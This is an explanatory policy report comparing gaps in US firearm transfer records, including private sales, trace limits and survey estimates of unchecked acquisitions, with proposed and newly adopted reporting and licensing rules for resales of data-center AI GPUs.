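# Private Sales as a Gap in Transfer Reporting: Firearms and Data-Center GPUs

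## How guns and AI chips are tracked when they change hands

Transfer reporting is a way of controlling a good by recording who passes it to whom. A transfer is any change in who owns or holds an item, whether by sale, gift, loan or lease, and a transfer reporting rule requires someone to record it or report it to an authority. In the United States, such a rule covers only part of the firearms trade. A federally licensed dealer must record every gun sold to a customer, but if that customer later sells the gun to a neighbour, federal law generally requires no record. The second sale is a private sale, meaning the seller holds no dealer's licence.

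A similar problem affects the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. US export law restricts who abroad may have the most powerful ones, but smugglers still move them to China. If the government required owners to report chip transfers, small resales might escape the rule much as private gun sales escape the gun records. That depends first on how the two systems work.

### One pistol, from factory to private resale

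The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in guns to have a federal licence. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, enforces the Act. There were 128,960 active licensees in fiscal 2024, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule on how long dealers must keep their records. Someone who sells a gun occasionally doesn't need a licence. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* restates that the requirement applies to sellers who intend to buy and sell guns repeatedly, mainly for profit.

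The manufacturer of a new pistol marks it with a serial number and records which wholesaler receives it. The wholesaler logs the pistol's arrival and its later shipment to a retail shop. Each business keeps its own logs, which the trade calls acquisition and disposition records.

The first buyer fills in Form 4473, the Firearms Transaction Record, and the dealer then runs a background check. According to *Firearms*, a guide for members of Congress (Cohen and Long, 2025), the dealer contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) by phone or online. Staff there search official records to see whether the buyer belongs to any of nine classes of people the law bars from having a gun, including fugitives, people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and people under certain domestic violence orders. The answer is usually "proceed" or "denied".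 It can also be "delayed", and if three business days pass with no final answer, the dealer may choose to hand over the pistol, unless state law forbids it.

The FBI must destroy an approved buyer's identifying details from the background check within 24 hours. The dealer keeps the sale form, and since August 2022 has had to do so for as long as the business exists. A dealer who goes out of business must send these records to ATF within 30 days. Otherwise, dealers must report a sale to ATF at the time only in special cases, such as when one buyer purchases two or more handguns from the same dealer within five business days.

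If the first buyer later sells the pistol to a neighbour in the same state, the Gun Control Act requires no record of the sale, according to ATF's *What recordkeeping procedures should be followed...*. Federal regulations, published on the government's eCFR website, require Form 4473 only for transfers by a licensee, and the offence of failing to make or keep the records is also limited to those transfers. Federal law does not require a background check either, but the seller may not sell the gun if he knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the law bars the buyer from having one.

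A private seller cannot check a buyer's background directly, because only licensees may request a NICS check. A seller who wants one has to take the buyer to a dealer and ask the dealer to run it. A sale to a resident of another state must go through a licensed dealer, and some states have universal background check laws, which require a check for private sales as well as dealers' sales.

Even a private sale with a background check may leave no lasting record. In May 2026, ATF proposed that dealers who run checks for private parties keep the forms for only 90 days, or five years if NICS denies the buyer. ATF reasons that a longer period could discourage checks, because some people would sell without one rather than leave their names in a dealer's file. The agency may well be right, but after 90 days an investigator would find no more trace of a checked private sale than of an unchecked one.

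### Why a police trace stops at the first buyer

If police recover the pistol at a crime scene years later, they send its description to ATF's National Tracing Center, the only office in the country that traces crime guns. According to an ATF flow chart (2023), staff check that the description fits a real firearm, then search the records of the manufacturer or importer, the wholesaler, and the retail dealer in turn. When they find the Form 4473, they give the buyer's name to the police. If one of these businesses has closed, they search its surrendered files. The center held about 1.3 billion images of such files in mid-2025. It processed nearly 655,000 trace requests in fiscal 2025, according to ATF's *Fact Sheet*.

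Each step of the trace relies on a record that names the next holder. The first buyer made no such record when he sold the pistol to his neighbour, so the trace ends with him. A later sale through a dealer does not necessarily help. If the neighbour had traded the pistol in at a second dealer, that dealer would have logged it and the next customer would have filled in a new Form 4473, but a trace that starts at the factory would have no record leading to the second dealer.

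ATF (2026) says that roughly 75 percent of trace requests produce a lead that police can use, which matches the 464,325 successful traces out of 614,995 reported in its proposed rule for fiscal 2024. But the lead is the name of someone who once bought the gun from a shop, and that is only sometimes the person police want. After the shooting at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, the trace identified Robert Crimo III as the original purchaser, and police arrested him within hours. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, the trace led to the rifle's original purchaser, but ATF needed separate intelligence to identify the shooter.

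For guns that ATF traced to a purchaser between 2017 and 2021, the median time between the last known purchase and recovery was 1,293 days, about three and a half years. A gun could have several private owners in that time, and a trace doesn't show how many it had, if any.

### The ban on a central registry

ATF cannot mend the chain by pooling the records it does have a right to see. Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) sets out four provisions that together rule out a national register of most guns:

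- Since fiscal 1979 Congress has barred ATF from spending money on centralising dealers' records. This began as a reaction to a Carter administration proposal that dealers report their sales every quarter, and Congress made it permanent in the spending act for fiscal 2012, passed in November 2011.
- The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 forbids any new rule that would set up a system of registration of guns, gun owners or gun transactions.
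- The Brady Act of 1993, which created the background check, forbids the use of its records to build such a system, except for people whom the law bars from having guns.
- The fourth provision is the 24-hour rule for destroying the details of approved buyers.

The exceptions are registers kept by several states and a separate federal register, dating from the National Firearms Act of 1934, that covers machine guns and a few other kinds of weapon. National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* reports that ATF stopped requiring people to register silencers and short-barreled rifles and shotguns in the federal register in October 2026, after a federal court in Texas ruled against the requirement.

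For ordinary guns, ATF stores closed dealers' files as images that staff can find by serial number but cannot search by the owner's name. Gun rights groups still argue that an archive of this size could become a list of owners, and that such a list would lead to confiscation. Some members of Congress also argue that the 2022 rule on keeping dealers' records indefinitely exceeds ATF's authority and may breach two of the bans on a gun registry. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, written for the gun-control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) answers that four legal provisions already forbid a registry. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, faulted some of ATF's systems but found that the archive of closed dealers' records complied with the law.

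ATF's 2026 proposal would partly address the gun groups' worry. Dealers could discard most records after 20 or 30 years, and ATF would purge its own archive on a similar schedule. Parsons warns that this could hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year. That estimate matches ATF's tables, which list 49,920 traces in fiscal 2024 that relied on records more than 20 years old, or about 11 percent of successful traces. With a 30-year limit, the figure would have been 29,377. The two sides largely agree on the count but disagree about whether those traces justify the cost to dealers and the size of the archive.

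### What an AI chip is and what export law covers

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. GPUs were first built to draw images on screens, but this ability also suits them to training and running AI models. Data-center GPUs, such as the H100 made by the American company Nvidia, are built to do this work in server racks and are also called AI accelerators or AI chips. A new top-end chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, depending on the model and seller. In 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of its Blackwell generation at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip. A standard server holds eight, so its GPUs would cost $240,000 to $320,000 at that price.

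The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US export controls on AI chips. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and the rules still apply after the chip leaves the country. They cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, for example when a Californian firm sends a server to a distributor in Malaysia. A reexport is a shipment of the item from one foreign country to another, as when the distributor ships the server to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses the item, or for what, while it stays in the same foreign country, as when the distributor sells the server to another Malaysian company.

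Smugglers often divert GPUs in later transfers, meaning they move the controlled chips to a person or country barred from having them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the news site Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually starts with a shell company or distributor in a third country that has imported the GPUs legally. He said the company then relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, in quantities ranging from a handful of GPUs to shipments of 10,000.

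The control on changes of use also seems to be getting tighter. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that, since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule can require a data center abroad to get a licence for chips it already has if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips don't move.

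A sale from one American owner to another is neither an export nor an in-country transfer. If a company in Texas sells an H100 to a company in Ohio, the chip stays in the United States, and an in-country transfer is by definition one within a foreign country. An ordinary sale of this kind needs no export licence, and the export rules do not require either party to report it to BIS. The seller still may not sell a chip that he knows is about to go abroad in breach of the rules, an obligation similar to a private gun seller's.

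The main bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would not change that position, at least on the wording made public so far. It would require security features on controlled chips so that the government could tell whether somebody had diverted them. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which applies to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defense package with minimal changes, but it was not yet law. A chip notification rule, a proposed duty to tell the government when controlled AI chips change owner or place, could reach sales inside the United States only if it were written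 to cover them.

### Two reasons why a transfer goes unrecorded

Private gun sales go unrecorded for two reasons, which call for different remedies. In some states the law does not require a record, so a man who sells his pistol to a neighbour without one breaks no law. In others the law requires a check or a record, but some buyers and sellers ignore it. If the same neighbours lived in a state with a universal background check law and skipped the visit to the dealer, they would be breaking that law, but the police would still have no record of the sale. A 2015 survey, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, suggests that both reasons matter, since 57 percent of private buyers went without a check in states that did not regulate private sales, compared with 26 percent in states that required one.

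A legislature can close a legal gap by rewriting the statute. Noncompliance is harder to fix, because the government has to find people who leave no records or make compliance so easy that few people evade the law. A count of unrecorded transfers that doesn't separate legal gaps from noncompliance cannot show how much a new law would achieve.

With chips, the split between noncompliance and a legal gap runs roughly along the US border. A Malaysian distributor who sends H100s to China without the necessary licence is breaking existing export law. A Texan who sells H100s to a broker in Ohio, someone who buys and resells without being an authorised distributor, is using a legal gap. If the broker then smuggles the chips out of the country, investigators who start from Nvidia's sales records may be unable to trace them past the Texan unless he kept an invoice and is willing to show it. Police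 tracing a pistol can get stuck at its first buyer in the same way.

Like private gun sales, small GPU resales could go unrecorded, either legally or because sellers don't comply. A rule that bound only Nvidia and its authorised distributors would copy the gun system, and owners could legally resell without reporting. If the rule bound every owner, there would be no legal gap, but a sale would still go unrecorded if someone selling eight used GPUs didn't file the report.

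## What a chip notification rule would cover and leave out

US law does not generally require the owner of an AI chip to report a resale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contains the most precisely worded proposal for such a requirement. Its appendix has about a page of draft regulation that BIS could add to the export rules. The draft would apply to every owner, so it could cover later resales as well as the first sale, but only when a transfer involves a larger quantity of chips and some foreign element.

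### The CNAS draft, clause by clause

An owner would have to report to BIS when more than 100 controlled items change location or ownership within any three months and the change involves a foreign place or party. Controlled items here means those in category 4A090 of the export control list, which covers AI servers and other assemblies built around AI chips. Loose chips are in a separate category, 3A090, which Grunewald and Fist do not list.

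An ownership change means a sale, a gift or a transfer between affiliated companies, even if the item never moves. A location change is any move from one physical address to another, including a move between two buildings of the same company or a short trip to an exhibition. A cloud company that shifted 150 GPUs from one Malaysian data center to another would have to report the move even though it sold nothing. Federal law does not require people to report moving their hunting rifles to a new home.

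A sale can also count when the chips stay in the United States. If a Texas company sells 150 H100s to a firm in Singapore and the chips keep running in Texas, the seller must report the sale because the new owner is foreign. Grunewald and Fist do not define "foreign entity", so it is unclear whether the Singaporean firm's American subsidiary would count as one.

Whoever owned the chips before the transfer files the report, and the buyer files nothing. The report consists of the purchase order, if there is one, and a spreadsheet with a row for each item. Each row lists the item's serial number, product name and export category, and whether the owner has declared it lost. It also lists the name, address and telephone number of the new owner and of whoever runs the site where the item will be, along with the expected dates of the transfer.

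Each report would therefore name the next holder, which is the information missing when someone sells a pistol privately. BIS would also keep the reports in one database, which Congress has forbidden ATF to build for guns. If investigators learned the serial number of an H100 in Shenzhen, they could find its last reported owner in a single search, whereas a gun trace has to start at the manufacturer and follow the chain of sales.

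The deadline is the last day of the month after the transfer, so it can pass before the three-month count makes the transfer reportable. Suppose an owner sells 60 GPUs abroad in January and 60 more in March. The January sale becomes reportable only when the total passes 100 in March, but its deadline was the end of February. BIS could fix this by adding one sentence. It would also have to make the wording consistent, because some clauses refer only to "exports" while the main one covers changes of ownership without a shipment.

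### Transfers outside the draft

Several kinds of transfer would go unreported without anyone breaking the rule:

- Sales between American owners inside the United States, whatever their size. These include Nvidia's own sales to American customers, so BIS would have no full list of serial numbers to start from.
- Transfers by any owner, anywhere, who stays at or below 100 items in every three-month period.
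- Loans and leases, unless the chips also move to a new address.
- Chips that owners already hold when the rule begins, until those chips next move or change hands. Nobody has to file an opening inventory.

The first two exclusions can apply to the same chips. If a failed start-up in California sells 360 H100s to a broker in Ohio, nobody has to report the sale. If the broker then exports 90 of them every quarter for a year, he doesn't have to notify BIS of any of the four shipments. He may need an export licence, depending on the destination, but a notification rule is supposed to alert BIS to sellers who don't apply for one.

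Grunewald and Fist offer the draft as a leaner version of an earlier proposal, one that BIS could adopt without a larger budget or new legal powers. They did not intend it to track chips inside the United States. A rule about foreign transfers is well targeted at smuggling through shell companies in Asia, but it would do much less about smugglers who buy from Americans who own a few servers.

### Testing the limit of 100

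The same paper's figures allow a rough test of the threshold. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They describe this as an extrapolation from known cases. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn values for each uncertain input to produce a range of results.

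In the main part of the model, many small vendors each sell a modest number of chips into China. In July 2024, reporters described about 70 sellers openly advertising controlled Nvidia GPUs, 25 of whom they could verify. Grunewald and Fist allow for 38 to 150 vendors. Their tally of news reports averages about 200 GPUs per vendor per year, or about 50 a quarter. A vendor selling at that rate would never have to notify BIS.

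However, 70 vendors selling 200 GPUs each would move only 14,000 a year, a tenth of the median estimate. The model's total is much larger because it assumes each vendor sells between 17 and 1,000 GPUs a month. Grunewald and Fist chose the upper figure because reporters had found some vendors with regular orders in the hundreds and single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. The geometric mean of that range is about 130 a month, or 390 a quarter, almost four times the limit.

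It is unclear whether a server holding eight GPUs would count as one item or eight. The table counts each GPU as one item.

| GPUs per seller per quarter | Where the figure comes from | Notification due? | Yearly total from 70 sellers | Sellers needed to move 140,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Average in news reports | No | 14,000 | 700 |
| 100 | Highest quantity below the reporting duty | No | 28,000 | 350 |
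| 390 | Middle of the modelled range | Yes | about 109,000 | about 90 |
| 3,000 | Top of the modelled range | Yes | 840,000 | about 12 |

If every seller stayed at 100 GPUs a quarter, it would take 350 of them to move 140,000 in a year. That is five times the number of sellers reporters found and more than twice the top of Grunewald and Fist's range. So either smuggling through small vendors was well below the median estimate, and much of it could fit under the limit, or it was about that large, and most of the chips passed through sellers well above the limit. The stock some sellers advertised on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese web forum, suggests larger sellers. Those offering single cards listed about 400 GPUs on average, and those offering servers listed about 1,200. But Grunewald and Fist warn that some of these listings are probably fake.

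The limit would not exempt the other kind of smuggler in the model, a real cloud company in Southeast Asia that orders 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and sends at least 40 percent of them to China. Even the smallest such company would divert at least 1,000 GPUs a quarter.

All of this assumes that each vendor trades under one name. According to Grunewald and Fist, setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days. In one case they describe, a Chinese buyer paid $120 million for about 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, a shell that sold 100 chips a quarter would take in $5 million. Seventy vendors with five shells each would make 350 sellers, and the cost of the shells would be small compared with the profit.

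Splitting would hide only part of the chain, because the limit applies to every owner in it. A Malaysian distributor that sold 100 GPUs to each of five shells in one quarter would exceed the limit and have to report all 500, with their serial numbers and the names of the shells. BIS would then see five little-known companies each buying exactly 100 GPUs, and would lose track of the chips only when the shells passed them on. A trace would still end with a first buyer, but somebody might find that buyer suspicious before any chip turned up in China.

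This works only if a large seller further up the chain obeys the rule. A broker who buys used GPUs from dozens of small American owners has no such supplier, and if he stays under 100 a quarter, BIS receives no notifications to examine.

A smuggler already shipping chips to China without a licence will not file a notification, whatever the quantity threshold. The threshold matters for any distributors and resellers around him who would file if the law required it. Exempting them adds a legal gap to the smuggler's noncompliance.

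### Why have a limit, and how people get round one

BIS is a small agency, with an enforcement budget of about $55 million in 2024 and, by Grunewald and Fist's count, one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Reports about single cards could overwhelm it. The wide definition of a location change makes this worse, because without a threshold, a university would have to report taking one server abroad for a week's demonstration. For a separate proposal, whistleblower rewards, Grunewald and Fist similarly suggest a $1 million floor to keep trivial cases away from BIS. At $50,000 a chip, their notification threshold is about $5 million.

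The other usual reason for exempting small sellers is the burden of reporting. But according to the proposal, large sellers already track this information and could automate the reports, while small distributors sell so few chips that they could file by hand. If that is right, a distributor who sells 50 GPUs a quarter could manage a 50-row spreadsheet, and the burden is a weak reason for an exemption.

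In other fields, people have long split transactions to avoid reports. A gun buyer can avoid the report that dealers make to ATF on multiple handgun sales by buying from several dealers, since no dealer sees the others' sales, or by returning to the same dealer a week later. Each purchase still leaves a Form 4473 in a dealer's file, so a trace can reach the buyer. But a GPU sale below the CNAS limit would leave BIS with no record of who bought the chips.

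The authorities can often see when someone splits a cash transaction. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, and since 1986 it has been a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty to this in 2015. After his bank asked about a series of $50,000 withdrawals, he began taking out less than $10,000 at a time. The bank could notice the change because it handled every withdrawal, large or small, but nobody has a similar view of GPU resales.

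The CNAS draft would stop the simplest kind of splitting. Because the count runs over any three months, an owner gains nothing by sending 300 GPUs abroad in four weekly lots of 75. But no clause adds together the sales of companies under common control or makes splitting an offence in its own right. The export regulations forbid acting with intent to evade them, which might cover a vendor selling through five shell companies if BIS could prove that the shells were meant for evasion.

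### Convergence Analysis's register

A 2024 proposal from Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, would have manufacturers register with BIS the high-end AI chips they sell, and would require reports of later transfers. Because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, the group expected the government to need the cooperation of only two or three companies for registration. These registrations would supply the starting list of chips that the CNAS draft lacks.

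The two proposals also differ over which resales are easy to regulate. Convergence Analysis notes that the United States already requires American organisations to report transfers of some goods, such as defense articles. Requiring a Texan to report a sale of GPUs to a broker in Ohio would follow that precedent, but the CNAS draft would not cover that sale. The group found no precedent for requiring reports of sales between two foreign companies. It thought the government would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that refused to report. It expected allied governments to object.

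Grunewald and Fist are more optimistic. They argue that BIS can require notifications under its existing powers, and that small foreign distributors will comply because penalties are heavy and Nvidia could stop supplying them. So the CNAS draft relies on the reports that Convergence Analysis considers hardest to get.

Convergence Analysis also considered security features built into the chips, but concluded that they would be difficult to implement and could probably be bypassed. It thought the executive branch was unlikely to require them. A later bill in Congress would instead make security features compulsory and reports optional.

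### What the Chip Security Act would make people report

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exporters to tell BIS whenever a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern, according to Grunewald and Fist. That duty is weaker in a later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which was offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill. Under this version, the Commerce Secretary could choose among security mechanisms such as location checks by software, on-site inventories and periodic statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The final regulation "may include" a duty to tell BIS when the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

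Even if Commerce adopted that duty, an ordinary resale would not trigger it. An owner in Thailand could sell an H100 to a neighbour, and neither would have to report the sale as long as the chip kept passing its checks. The amendment also does not specify who would have to report, and Commerce would have to ask for public comment on which categories of people the regulation should bind.

Another clause comes closer to creating a register. The Secretary "may" verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and may keep a record of each covered product's location and current user. To compile that record, the Secretary could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a chip bound for a foreign country. That could include a later private owner abroad who resells a chip, but he would not have to report anything until Commerce asked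 him, and Commerce would first have to know that he existed.

Huizenga's amendment has no equivalent of the 100-item limit, so it would cover even a single data-center GPU. But it does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The Secretary could also waive all the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and that enough comparable foreign chips are on the market.

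The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". In June the wording changed to "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that Commerce would make, which gives the department more say over how much it has to do.

Congressional negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, 2026, though Eastland's unnamed sources expected it within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defense package, as they have every year for half a century. If the June timetable survives, Commerce would have 270 days from enactment to propose regulations and a year to finish them, so a reporting duty would be unlikely before late 2027.

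### What the November 2026 licensing rules add

The Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim rule that tightened control over data centers abroad, also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement covers transfers within each country too, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

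For resales in those five countries, this goes further than the CNAS draft would. A Malaysian distributor who wants to sell 40 H100s to another Malaysian company now has to apply to BIS for a licence before the sale. Under the draft, he would not have had to file a notification, because 40 is under the limit. The licence requirement depends on the chip, the country and the buyer, not on a quarterly total, so he can't avoid it by splitting the sale.

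BIS makes an exception for chips going to companies that have their headquarters in the United States, or whose ultimate parent does, as long as someone files reports, but law firms disagree about who must file them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it is the exporter, reexporter or transferor, so the party handing over the chips would report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that the American-owned recipients must report every month. If Morrison Foerster is right, the duty would pass to each new seller who relied on the exception, much as in the CNAS draft. If Katten is right, the duty would stay with the company that holds the chips, and the reports might work more like a running inventory.

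The rule requires anyone who supplies chips to a data center to get a licence if they know that the data center, or a group of linked ones, will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100s, which score 15,824 each. Morrison Foerster explain that the requirement also applies to someone who acquired the chips later and had no part in the original sale.

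That control relies on licences and private records more than on reports. A seller must warn the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS approval, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also expects the seller to obtain and keep records of the data center's checks on its own customers. Like a gun dealer's Form 4473, these records stay in the seller's files, so BIS would have to know which seller to ask.

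The new rule also bears on the disagreement about how far BIS's authority extends. As WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS now claims authority over foreign companies that hold AI chips after export. This makes a duty on foreign resellers look less novel than it did to Convergence Analysis in 2024. But WilmerHale also notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS has a stronger legal basis for regulating the sale of physical chips than for regulating the rental of computing time. The rule is open for comment until January 19, 2027.

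Outside the five countries and those that already needed licences, an ordinary resale abroad can still go unreported. Grunewald and Fist mention merchants in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan who shipped Nvidia hardware to Hong Kong, on its way to Shenzhen. Resales in Malaysia and Indonesia now need a licence or fall under the reporting exception. Japan is not on the new list, so one Japanese company could sell 150 GPUs to another without telling BIS, unless it knew that they were bound for China or a restricted data center. The CNAS draft would require a report of that sale.

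## How many gun acquisitions bypass a background check

The licensing rules and proposals for GPUs are too new for anyone to know how many resales they miss. For guns, researchers have twice estimated the bypass share, meaning the share of acquisitions made without the required or intended check. Politicians quoted the first estimate as 40 percent, and the second was 22 percent. Both are easy to misread because the share depends heavily on which acquisitions are counted in the total.

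Suppose ten people get guns in a year. Seven buy from shops and have a background check. Two buy from friends, and one of them has a dealer run a check. The tenth inherits a rifle without a check. The people who got a gun without a check make up 20 percent of everyone who got one, 11 percent of buyers if the heir is left out, and 50 percent of private buyers. If one shop customer bought 11 guns and everyone else got one, the ten people acquired 20 guns, and 10 percent of those guns changed hands without a check.

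Federal statistics don't show how many gun acquisitions bypass a background check. The FBI ran 1,780,230 checks in May 2026, but many were for gun permits. The industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, removes those and arrives at 1,105,758. Even that total leaves out most private sales, as AmmoLand's *May 2026 NICS Checks Show Gun Demand Rising as NFA Numbers Surge* (2026) acknowledges. The total also counts one check when a buyer gets several guns at once, and omits buyers whose state permit replaces the check. Researchers therefore have to ask gun owners to find out how many people got a gun without a check.

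### The 1994 survey behind the 40 percent claim

In November and December 1994, a polling firm telephoned a random sample of American adults for a survey funded by the Justice Department. *Guns in America* (Cook and Ludwig, 1996) reported the results. Of the 2,568 people interviewed, 789 owned a gun, and only 251 had acquired one in the previous two years. The 40 percent claim is based on those 251 people's answers.

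The interviewers asked those 251 people where the gun came from and whether the seller was a licensed dealer, but not whether they had undergone a background check. People who later cited the figure treated a dealer's sale as a checked sale, though often there had been no check. Federal checks began in 1994, partway through the two-year period, and at first covered only handguns. Someone who bought a rifle from a dealer in 1993 therefore counts as checked in the 40 percent claim, even though federal law required no check. The true share of guns acquired without a check may well have been higher than 40 percent at the time.

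The answers about dealers were also ambiguous. Cook and Ludwig counted 57 percent of the guns as coming from dealers if they included only purchases from sellers the buyer was sure were licensed. The figure rose to 64 percent when they added trades and doubtful cases, and to 74 percent when they added gifts and inheritances for which the owner had named a dealer as the source. They were wary of that last group because dealers presumably don't give guns away. More likely, a relative had bought the gun from a dealer, and the sale form may have been in the relative's name.

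The share of guns acquired outside the licensed trade was 26 to 43 percent, depending on the definition. Cook and Ludwig settled on 30 to 40 percent, or about two million guns a year. A shorter version for the government, the National Institute of Justice's *Guns in America* (1997), rounded the dealers' share to about 60 percent, leaving 40 percent for other sources, but kept the two million figure. These numbers are not quite consistent. The survey implied 13.7 million acquisitions over two years, so two million a year is about 30 percent of the total, and 40 percent would be 2.7 million a year.

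With a sample of 251, the 40 percent estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points from chance alone, before any allowance for weighting. People who refused to take part may also have differed from those who agreed. The response rate was 59 percent if it includes people who were willing but never finished an interview, and 44 percent if it doesn't. Cook and Ludwig called this low and urged caution.

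They also counted only one acquisition per person. The survey implied that Americans acquired 4.4 million new guns a year, while manufacturing and import figures for 1994 showed 7.2 million. Much of the difference probably comes from people who bought several guns. If the missing 2.8 million guns all came from dealers, and the survey missed no private transfers, the 40 percent would fall to about 28 percent of guns.

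Cook and Ludwig presented their result as a sign that earlier writers had exaggerated the private trade, but supporters of universal background checks used it to show how large that trade was. According to The Trace (2017), a news site that covers gun violence, President Obama and other Democrats argued after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting that as many as 40 percent of guns were sold without a check. Hillary Clinton went further in October 2015, telling a rally that 40 percent were sold at gun shows and online. In the 1994 survey, 60 percent of guns came from shops, 17 percent from relatives, 12 percent from acquaintances and 3 percent through the mail, which leaves at most 8 percent for gun shows and everything else.

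The National Rifle Association (NRA) called the 40 percent estimate a "lie", and other gun groups said it was outdated and inaccurate. They were right that it was old and that it measured all acquisitions, including gifts, rather than sales. But neither point means the private trade was small. Even under the definition that attributes the most guns to dealers, about a quarter came from other sources.

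### The 2015 survey

The next national estimate came two decades later, in *Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks* (Miller, Hepburn and Azrael, 2017), and was based on questions about the checks themselves. The survey firm GfK had an online panel of about 55,000 randomly recruited adults. In April 2015 it invited 7,318 of them, including extra gun owners and veterans, and later weighted the answers to match the population. Of the 3,949 who finished, 2,072 owned a gun. In November GfK asked the owners still on the panel when they had got their latest gun, and 1,613 replied.

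GfK asked owners whether they had undergone a background check when they got the gun, and whether the seller had asked to see a firearm licence or permit. Miller, Hepburn and Azrael counted a yes to either question as a check. This makes sense in states where the police check people before issuing a permit. But it could also count a sale in which a private seller glanced at a concealed-carry permit and ran no check, which would understate the share of acquisitions that bypass a check.

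About 29 percent of owners had acquired their most recent gun in the previous two years, and 22 percent of that group had done so without a background check. The table gives the result for each denominator, with its 95 percent confidence interval. The last column is a rough estimate of the simple random sample size that would produce an interval that wide.

| Group | Share without a check | 95% interval | Equivalent sample |
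|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who got a gun in the past two years | 22% | 16–27% | 220 |
| Those who bought it | 13% | 8–18% | 170 |
| Those who bought it privately | 50% | 35–65% | 43 |
| Private buyers in states regulating private sales | 26% | 5–47% | 17 |
| Private buyers in other states | 57% | 40–75% | 31 |
| Those who bought from a friend or acquaintance | 77% | 62–92% | 30 |
| Those who bought online | 45% | 9–82% | 7 |
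| All owners, whenever they got their latest gun | 42% | 38–45% | 760 |

The overall figure is fairly reliable, but the online figure of 45 percent is close to worthless because its interval, 9 to 82 percent, is compatible with almost any view of internet gun sales. News reports often gave the 45 percent without the interval.

The gap between the two groups of states is 31 points, but given the intervals it could be anywhere from about 4 to 58. The 26 percent also includes both legal and illegal sales. Fifteen states and Washington, DC, regulated private sales by July 2013, the date Miller, Hepburn and Azrael used for recent acquisitions. All of them covered handguns, but only 11 covered rifles and shotguns. A man who bought a deer rifle from a neighbour where the law covered only handguns would be counted in the 26 percent without having broken the law. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence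 of how well sellers obey such laws.

Private sales here meant purchases anywhere other than a store or pawnshop, including online and at gun shows. Licensed dealers also sell at gun shows, where they must run checks. Counting their customers as private buyers would lower the 50 percent share of sales without a check, so the share for sales between two unlicensed people could be higher.

The share of acquisitions without a background check also depends on whether gifts are counted. The Trace reports that 80 percent of recent acquirers had bought their gun. If 13 percent of those buyers had no check, they account for only about 10 of the 22 percentage points. The rest, slightly more than half, comes from people who were given a gun, inherited it or got it some other way without buying it. Even if everyone obeyed it, a law requiring checks for every private sale would not affect those acquisitions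 unless it also covered gifts.

### Did the share really fall?

In Northeastern University's *New study finds 1 in 5 US gun owners obtained firearm without background check*, Miller said it was unclear how much of the fall from 40 to 22 percent came from the change in questions. He and his co-authors nonetheless thought the fall was mostly real. When they counted everyone who answered "don't know" first as checked and then as unchecked, the 2015 estimate ranged only from 18 to 26 percent. The 1994 estimate stayed between 36 and 43 percent under their alternative definitions.

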